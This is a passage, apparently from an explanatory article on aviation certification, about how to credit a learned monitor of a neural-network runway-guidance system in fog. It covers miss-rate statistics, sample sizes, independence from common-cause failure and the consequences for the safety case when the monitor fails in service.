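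But the fault tree requires the miss rate among *wrong outputs*, and estimating that takes more data than the fog test above provides. Suppose the network was wrong on 46 of the 93 approaches, including the one the monitor missed. The upper bound on the miss rate for wrong outputs is then about 10%, so the applicant can claim that the monitor reduces unnoticed wrong guidance in this fog by a factor of 10, not 20.

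A more accurate network makes the monitor's contribution harder to prove, because it produces fewer wrong outputs to test the monitor on. To show a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the applicant needs 59 wrong outputs, all caught by the monitor. Collecting them takes about 118 fog approaches if the network is wrong on half of them, and about 2,950 if it is wrong on 2%. Engineers could provoke wrong outputs with simulated fog, but the result would apply only to the simulation.

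If the safety case takes credit for a learned monitor at level C, the applicant has to provide learning assurance for the monitor too, with its own data, design domain and evidence of performance. The applicant must also show that the same cause won't make both the monitor and the vision system fail. A check based on satellite position or the known dimensions of a runway avoids much of this work and can detect some errors on familiar images.

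For now, the stronger position is that a learned monitor should supplement learning assurance and design-domain checks without replacing any of the evidence for them. An exception is easiest to justify for a named condition at level C or D, with a measured miss rate among wrong outputs and an independent barrier behind the monitor. If the monitor fails to detect four of the first 20 fog approaches in service, the consequences depend on whether the applicant took credit for it. If the applicant took no credit, withdrawing the claim removes an extra protection, but the rest of the safety case remains valid. If the applicant did take credit, the fault tree no longer supports the approval, and the operator may have to stop using the guidance until someone repairs the case.
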